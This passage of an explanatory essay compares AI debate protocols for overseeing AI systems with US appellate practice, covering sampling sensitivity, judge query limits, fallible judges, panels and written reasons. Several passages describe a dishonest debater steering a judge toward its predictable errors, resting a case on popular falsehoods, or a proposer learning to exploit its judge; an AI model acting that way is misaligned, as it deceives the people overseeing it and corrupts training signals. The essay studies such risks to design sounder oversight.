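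Their example is a claim that the judge will accept if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose the proposer says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them really do, so the proposer must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who checks one paper at random from the proposer's two thirds therefore has at least a

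(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

chance of exposing a lie. The chance that ten independent checks all miss is at most 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so they expose a lie at least 94% of the time. The critic doesn't need to know in advance which papers are bad, or even whether any are.

Suppose the proposer relies on 50 papers out of 99. If just one of them does not support the claim, the proposer no longer has a majority, but checking one paper at random may have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. The critic would need to read 47 of the 50 to have a 94% chance.

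The table shows how the odds change with the size of the claimed majority. The last column gives the odds when the critic can pick the same paper more than once.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest false ones if there is no majority | Sensitivity | Chance of exposure, one check | Chance of exposure, ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 18% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 69% |
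| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 95% |
| 90 | 41 | 2.2 | 46% | 99.8% |

The sensitivity, ρ, measures how hard it is to find a decisive error. The critic gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If the critic picks sub-claims at random, in proportion to the weights that give this smallest sum, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error when the conclusion is false.

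With 66 papers, for example, reversing the majority takes 17 errors, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, one error is enough, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

How an argument combines its parts matters more than how many parts it has. If Harlow's case needs all three of its propositions to be true, ρ is 3. If any one of them would be enough by itself, ρ is 1, because Harlow's conclusion can be false only if all three are false, so checking any one would expose the error.

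If the limit on ρ is, say, 4, the proposer in this protocol loses by relying on 50 papers out of 99, even if all 50 are sound. It would have to find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion. A court has no such rule, and may decide an appeal on a single precedent because the judges can read it. An argument that depends on one precedent can contain an error in only one place, so its sensitivity is 1. If it depended on 50 precedents, the clerks who check citations could read them all. Sampling is for cases where reading everything would take too long, or where each item raises its own dispute.

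Brent's lawyers would read Harlow's citations and attack the worst rather than choose at random. A critic that can recognise a bad citation should do the same, but the guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also covers a critic that can't.

This protocol handles the same class of arguments as prover–estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees, which apply to each question separately, not just on average. A critic can also follow the same rule against every proposer, while a good estimator may have to adapt to the prover it faces.

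### What depth costs

The judge may be unable to decide whether a paper supports the claim. The proposer might then say that most of the paper's experiments were sound, and defend each experiment by pointing to most of its measurements. Each extra level gives the critic another chance to pick a true sub-claim and lose track of the error.

If each of *d* levels has a sensitivity of ρ, the chance of finding an error in one debate may be as low as 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4, that is 1 in 4 for one level, 1 in 16 for two, and 1 in 1,024 for five. At these rates, a 94% chance of finding the error takes ten checks at one level and about 2,900 debates at five. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion or so bottom-level claims in a five-level argument where each claim splits into 99 sub-claims.

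No protocol can do much better under the assumptions that researchers usually make. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* includes a proof that if every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time must ask for at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*

human judgements. With five levels, ρ = 4 and an error rate of 10%, that is 820. The limit applies even if the checker can see the whole structure of the argument and has the help of an honest critic. If the checker asks too few questions, it is always possible to make the conclusion false by changing only answers that it is unlikely to ask for.

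The proof treats the person as a black box, meaning that they answer questions but nobody can inspect their reasoning. A protocol that used more knowledge of how people judge, or the critic's own ability to solve sub-problems, might avoid the limit. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

### A million steps and 23 bits

The judge may need to check much less if the critic can find the error. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to always decide a debate correctly.

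Suppose the dispute is about the result of a computation by a circuit of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one according to a simple rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output it says is wrong. The judge reads the critic's message and that gate's inputs and output, and checks whether the output follows the gate's rule.

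If the proposer's final result is wrong, at least one gate must break its rule, and an honest critic names it. If every gate is right, nothing the critic names will fail the check. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. It takes 20 bits to name one gate out of a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge therefore reads 23 bits, although the proposer has written a million. If the result depends on every one of a million input bits, no protocol can manage with fewer than 20.

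In ordinary computer text, 23 bits is less than three letters. A judge couldn't decide the roof case by reading three letters of a brief, because they would mean nothing without the surrounding text. A judge can interpret a gate's output without such context because everyone has agreed on the circuit in advance, so the judge already knows what each bit means and which rule applies.

Page references in a brief also help narrow what a judge has to check, since they let the judge go straight to page 530 of the contract. But to understand that page, the judge has to know what a schedule is and how the third amendment relates to the rest of the contract. Nobody has reduced the meaning of "notwithstanding clause 14" to logic gates, and Harlow and Brent would disagree about how to do it.

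The formula also leaves out the work of the debaters, who have unlimited computing power in this theory. An ordinary computer can check a million gates very quickly, so the omission matters mainly for larger problems, where the critic may be unable to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power among their open problems, along with judges whose procedure the debaters can't inspect.

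### When the judge is sometimes wrong

Many of these results treat the judge as an oracle, meaning that the judge's answers count as correct by definition. The guarantees then apply to what follows from those answers. If the judge believes something false, the strategy the theory counts as honest is to agree.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who can carry out a check incorrectly. They have one AI system defending a claim and no opponent, but their calculation also applies to the cited papers. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

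1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

In the example where the proposer cites two thirds of the papers, *q* is 3/4. The table shows the results when the judge makes ten checks and rejects the claim if any check fails, assuming that an honest proposer always supplies what the judge needs for each check.

| Checks done correctly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6% | 100% |
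| 99% | 5.8% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 6.6% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 34.9% |

The judge's mistakes do much more harm when a claim is true, because a true claim has to pass every check. Adding checks catches more false claims but also gives the judge more chances to reject a true one. Suppose a designer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. If the judge is right 99% of the time on each check, ten checks can't guarantee the first target. Eleven can, but they guarantee accepting only 89.5% of true claims, so no number of checks guarantees both targets.

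Dividing a claim can still help if small checks are easier to do properly. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a product of two matrices (grids of numbers) with the same total effort. Multiplying the matrices in full limits the chance of accepting a wrong answer to 6.2%. Five smaller randomised checks lower that limit to 3.3%, while the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct answer falls only from 93.8% to 91.1%. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is, and no people took part.

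The judge's mistakes are more dangerous when a debater can predict them. Suppose an honest proposer makes 100 true sub-claims, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one independently. The judge would then have a 99.4% chance of rejecting at least one, and a dishonest critic that knows which one can steer the debate to it and win. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an honest proposer with a suitable argument wins whatever the critic does, but only because the judge never errs. A designer could reduce the risk of steering by having software randomly choose which sub-claim to check, since the weights for that choice depend only on the argument's structure.

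That wouldn't stop a dishonest proposer. It writes the sub-claims, so it can build its case on false statements that people tend to believe, and every random check would then pass. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, as on an appellate panel. If three judges each independently make mistakes 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if most people wrongly believe that standing water can't harm a sound roof membrane, a debater can rest its case on that belief, and three judges may accept it as readily as one.

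## Deciding on the papers, without a hearing

An appellate panel that still has questions after reading the briefs can ask the lawyers at oral argument, but most federal appeals end without a hearing. Most AI debates also stop at the last written turn, so the judge has to decide from the transcript.

### When three judges can skip the hearing

Rule 34 requires a court to allow oral argument unless three judges who have examined the briefs and record unanimously agree that it is unnecessary (Second Circuit, *FRAP 34. Oral Argument*). They can do so if the appeal is frivolous, if earlier decisions have settled the decisive issue, or if the papers present the facts and arguments well enough that a hearing would not significantly help.

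The parties may agree to submit the case on the briefs, but the court can order argument anyway. In an opinion on FindLaw, a Seventh Circuit judge who had refused a motion to waive argument explained that consulting the rest of the panel was pointless because one judge already wanted a hearing. One judge can therefore insist on a hearing, although only two are needed to decide the appeal. In the Fourth Circuit, three randomly selected judges usually screen the case by reviewing the briefs and appendix, according to the court's *FAQs*.

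The latest official figures, in U.S. Courts' *Table B-10*, cover the year to 30 September 2025. Excluding consolidated cases and the Federal Circuit, the courts of appeals decided 24,318 appeals on the merits, 18,520 of them (76.2%) on the briefs. The share was 90.3% in the Third Circuit and 49.2% in the Second, although both apply the same rule.

Three years earlier, the national share of cases decided on the briefs was 79.0%, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-10* for 2022. Most of the change came from the Second Circuit, where the number of argued cases doubled from 602 to 1,211. In the other circuits combined, the share fell only slightly, from 79.8% to 79.1%.

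Over the long term, courts have decided a growing share of appeals without a hearing. *When Is Oral Argument Important?* (Duvall, 2007) put that share at just over 67% in 2001–02 and about 70% in 2004–05. Counsel Stack's *Rule 34* lists no amendment after December 2005, so the increase since then probably reflects the courts' habits and caseloads more than the wording of the rule.

### How often argument changes a judge's mind

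Federal appellate judges report that oral argument changes their view of the outcome in about 10% to 20% of argued cases, according to the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers' *Oral Argument Task Force Report* (2015). Judge Richard Arnold of the Eighth Circuit kept count for ten months and changed his mind in 26 of 157 cases, or 17%, according to Wolfson's *Oral Argument* (2002). Another judge, cited by Duvall, reached a firm inclination from the briefs in 80% of cases and kept it after argument in 80% of those, which implies that argument changed a firm inclination in about 16% of all his cases.

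Wolfson, an appellate judge in Illinois, asked sixteen judges on his court how often oral argument affected their decisions, even if it only confirmed what they already thought. Six said in at least half of argued cases, and six said in 15% or fewer. When he asked how often argument had changed their minds on an issue in the cases it affected, ten of the sixteen said 5% or less. For a judge affected by argument in half of cases, that means at most one argued case in forty.

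Except for Arnold's count, these figures are estimates from memory. They also describe individual judges, and one judge's change of mind may not change the result on a panel of three. A judge who changes sides does not necessarily move towards the right answer. Wolfson quotes Judge Ruggero Aldisert of the Third Circuit, who said that when he changed his mind, he usually did so because the lawyer's performance fell short of the brief.

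Duvall, a former law clerk, concluded that courts should hear fewer arguments and give the remaining ones more time, because argument matters only in close cases. The Academy answers that judges can't tell in advance in which cases argument will change their minds. If so, a court that halved its hearings would lose some useful ones.

Researchers have also studied whether oral argument affects votes. Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006), in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, compared the justices' votes with the grades Justice Harry Blackmun gave the lawyers who argued before him. Lawyers with better grades were more likely to win votes. But a lawyer with a stronger case or a better brief may also sound better in oral argument. Budziak and Lempert (2015), in *Assessing Threats to Inference with Simultaneous Sensitivity Analysis*, reanalysed the relationship and found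 that an unmeasured factor of this kind could plausibly account for it.

One small count suggests that appellants don't do worse without a hearing, though they might expect to. Bible's *Are Cases with No Oral Argument More Likely to be Affirmed?* reviewed 203 Sixth Circuit decisions from early 2015. The court reversed in 23% of the civil cases it decided without oral argument, compared with about 13% of all civil cases in 2014. Bible suggested that some errors are so plain from the record that the court doesn't need a hearing to see them.

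### Appeals that nobody argues

The Academy worries most about how a panel decides a case after skipping the hearing. In some courts, a lead judge drafts the decision and sends it to the second judge and then to the third, and they discuss the case only if one of them asks. A busy second judge may approve a trusted colleague's draft without studying the appeal. The third judge then sees two votes for the draft, doesn't know that only one judge has worked on the case, and has even less reason to study it. After an oral argument, by contrast, judges traditionally confer at once and can correct each other's misreadings.

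The Academy's members are mostly experienced appellate lawyers, who may be inclined to favour hearings. Its evidence comes from published counts of arguments and interviews with judges, neither of which can show how many unargued appeals the courts got wrong.

Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, tested a related worry, that overloaded judges affirm by default because most appeals fail. If so, adding judges should increase reversals. Howell analyzed over 700,000 published opinions from 24 state appellate courts and found no significant effect, but the estimates were imprecise. Published opinions are also poor evidence on inattention, since judges tend to publish the decisions they have thought about most.

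### Judges who can ask questions

In some debate experiments the judge reads a finished transcript, and in others the judge can question the debaters between rounds. Questions could fill gaps the debaters leave. For example, the claims manager might ask whether anything later in the contract changes the scope of Schedule F, and learn of the third amendment even if neither system had planned to quote it.

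The tests so far have not found a benefit from judges' questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported no significant gain. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs with the Qwen3.5-122B model, so they left questions out of their main experiment for simplicity.

A small test could easily miss a real effect. If questions changed 15% of verdicts, which is about how often argument changed Arnold's mind, and two thirds of those changes corrected errors, accuracy would rise by only 5 percentage points.

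There are better reasons to doubt that the result carries over to expert human judges. A judge has to know what is missing to ask a useful question. Wolfson uses questions to find out what he has overlooked, test his tentative conclusion and see what damage a ruling might do in later cases. A judge that can't follow a proof may have no tentative conclusion to test, and may not understand the answer it gets.

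An expert also learns from how a lawyer answers. When a lawyer avoids a question, Wolfson assumes there is no good answer. A language model can reply fluently and at length to almost anything, so a weak judge may not notice that it has avoided the question. The debater can also tell from a question what the judge is unsure about, and direct its persuasion there.

Some questions at oral argument are meant for the other judges. Duvall cites Justice Ginsburg's observation that judges use argument to persuade one another. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* suggests that they might want to do this before conference because a judge who has cast even a tentative vote there may lose face by changing it in front of colleagues. A single debate judge has no colleagues to persuade, so a hearing would not provide this benefit.

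Some courts also send the lawyers a "focus letter" before argument, naming the issues the judges want to hear about. The Academy wants more courts to do this. It also wants lawyers to request a hearing only after briefing has closed, and to say which points a hearing would help with.

### What to do when the judge is still unsure

A judge who is still unsure after reading the papers needs some way to decide. In an appeal, the standard of review supplies a starting presumption in favor of the district judge's decision. The presumption protects findings of fact and reasonable discretionary rulings, such as a refusal to extend a deadline, but not readings of a contract. It is strongest where the district judge was better placed to decide than the appellate judges are.

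A debate judge may be in a similar position. Suppose a proposer's answers are right 80% of the time, and a critic objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. In 100 debates the judge would see:

| | Critic objects | Critic does not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Answer right | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The critic catches nearly every mistake, but only 18 of the 42 answers it objects to, or 43%, are wrong. A judge who can't check further, and who considers accepting a wrong answer as bad as rejecting a right one, should therefore accept an answer even when the critic objects. Accepting every answer makes the judge right 80 times in 100, compared with 74 for rejecting every answer the critic objects to.

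The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the critic responds, the odds that the answer is wrong are 1 to 4. The critic is three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one (0.9/0.3), so an objection raises the odds to 3 to 4. After an objection, the answer would be more likely wrong than right only if the proposer were right less than 75% of the time.

The two mistakes may not be equally bad. Elasky and colleagues point out that in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns reward, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. With the figures above, the judge should reject every answer the critic attacks if wrongly accepting one is more than 1.33 times (24/18) as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

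Accepting every answer also makes the verdict useless as a training signal, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward. The developer could instead set the reward to the judge's probability that the answer is right, which would be 0.57 after an objection and 0.97 without one. An objection would then lower the reward, even though the judge would still favour the proposer.

A presumption based on the proposer's record also needs updating. If the proposer learns to exploit the judge and its accuracy falls to 60%, the same objection leaves a 67% chance that the answer is wrong, and the judge should now reject the answer. A judge that still assumed 80% accuracy would accept it, even though the proposer had become less reliable.

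Courts don't set their presumptions this way. U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* shows that the courts of appeals reversed in 7.9% of cases in the year to September 2025, and in 11.5% of the private civil cases that most resemble Harlow's. These figures don't measure how often district judges were wrong, because the panels deferred to them on many questions. A proposer's accuracy on test problems is easier to measure, but it may differ on the problems that matter.

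### More choices than accept or reject

Many debate protocols make the judge choose one of two answers, but a panel has more options. That year, the courts affirmed in 16,900 cases, reversed in 1,845 and remanded (sent back) another 246. Most of the rest were dismissals or rulings on whether a prisoner could appeal. Many reversals also send the case back for more work. A panel that isn't ready to decide can order more briefing.

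In the example above, a judge allowed to send answers back could accept the 58 that drew no objection, only two of which are wrong, and pass the other 42 to someone able to check them. The critic's objections are too unreliable to settle those 42 cases, but they are quite good at identifying which answers need checking.

A judge's confidence can serve the same purpose. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who had read a debate chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were correct 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85. But only 27.6% of judgements reached that level, so sending back the rest, which were correct about 56% of the time, would have left most questions undecided.

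### One judge or several

That experiment, which Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, also compared single judges with panels. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each defending an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Each of the 507 human participants took part in one session.

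Prior beliefs were central to the design. For each technology, the researchers defined a true and a false general belief, and about half the participants in each condition held the false one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also think US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

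Individual accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though those sessions included questions to the consultant.

The low starting point makes the gain look more impressive than it is. If participants had discarded their first answers and tossed a coin, their accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, so doubt alone could explain slightly more than half of the improvement. Of the 92 participants, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did afterwards, and with so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

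The table shows the percentage of correct answers before the debate and after each procedure. In a weighted vote, judges who say they are more confident count for more.

| Judges | Procedure | Before | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One judge | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People | Majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| People | Weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| People | Discussion | 52.0 | 62.2 |
| People, each with two AI models | Discussion | 50.5 | 57.1 |
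| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Weighted vote | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Discussion | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | Discussion | 61.3 | 64.3 |

Among the panels, only the two human votes were significantly more accurate after the debate than before it. No panel of AI models improved significantly.

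The researchers produced the human votes by grouping answers that people had given individually in the debate and discussion conditions, rather than by recruiting separate panels. Individually, those people were right 61.3% of the time after reading. Combining their answers added only about one percentage point with a majority vote and four with a weighted vote, so most of the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% came from the debate. Voting was unlikely to produce a large gain, because three judges who were each right 61.3% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach a correct majority 66.7% of the time.

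Discussing the question with each other didn't improve people's accuracy either. Groups of two to four talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion.

The AI panels were more artificial, because the researchers told each model which general belief to hold and then built panels in which either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged alone, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% if it had the true belief, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% if it had the false one. A vote among three such judges therefore mostly reflects the belief the researchers gave to two of them. Other models were more responsive to debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief went from 3.5% to 20.2%.

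Discussion made the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conform to the majority. In panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges and 5.1% of majority judges changed their answer, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority also abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

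Mixed panels did better. Discussion significantly raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that combined several models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these panels had been right 61.3% of the time before the debate, so part of the gain only recovered accuracy they had lost while reading it. The judges on these panels differed in persona as well as model, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

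Supreme Court justices may conform too. According to *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, they rarely change their votes after the conference except to join the majority. But a court of appeals doesn't have to reach a consensus on the result. A judge who thinks the other two have misread Schedule F can dissent, and Harlow can quote the dissent when it asks for a rehearing.

The results for AI judges have other limits. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, so a model that kept a false belief may have been obeying the first instruction rather than failing to follow the argument. Without assigned beliefs, most of the commercial models chose the right statement at least 84% of the time before reading anything, which left little for a debate to add. The questions did not require long chains of reasoning,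 and no outside expert had checked the statements. Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary and did not test voting with mixed panels.

### What written reasons add

Appellate judges usually have to explain their decisions. U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* shows that only 1,169 of the 24,318 decisions in the year to September 2025 were unsigned and without comment. The Eighth Circuit issued 996 of these, which made up more than half of its decisions. Across all circuits, 85.9% of decisions were unpublished, which generally means they don't bind later panels.

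Writing reasons can expose a mistake before the decision is final. A judge who wants to rule for Brent has to explain why the third amendment does not extend Schedule F to the south roof, and may find that no explanation works. The reasons also give the other two judges something specific to disagree with and show the losing side what to attack in a petition for rehearing or an appeal to the Supreme Court.

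An AI judge can write reasons too, and a reviewer can check some of them in much the same way. For example, anyone who could read the faulty grid program would have seen that it lacked the special rule for zero that the gpt-oss judge relied on. The reviewer needs the competence that the judge lacked, though checking one stated reason may be easier than judging the whole answer.

It is harder to know whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. A human judge's opinion may also leave out what persuaded the judge, but a higher court does not need to know this, because it reviews whether the law and the record support the judgment. A developer who trains a model on an AI judge's verdicts does need to know, because training will reward whatever sways the judge. If the AI judge favours long critiques but its opinions discuss only the algebra, a reviewer who checks the algebra may never notice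 the preference for length.

Developers can test a judge in a way that no court can, by running it again on an altered transcript. They can shorten the critique without changing its substance, swap the order of the speeches where the protocol allows it, or repair the fault that the judge gave as its reason for rejecting the answer. If the judge still rejects the repaired answer, either it had another reason that it did not mention or its decision never depended on the reason it gave.
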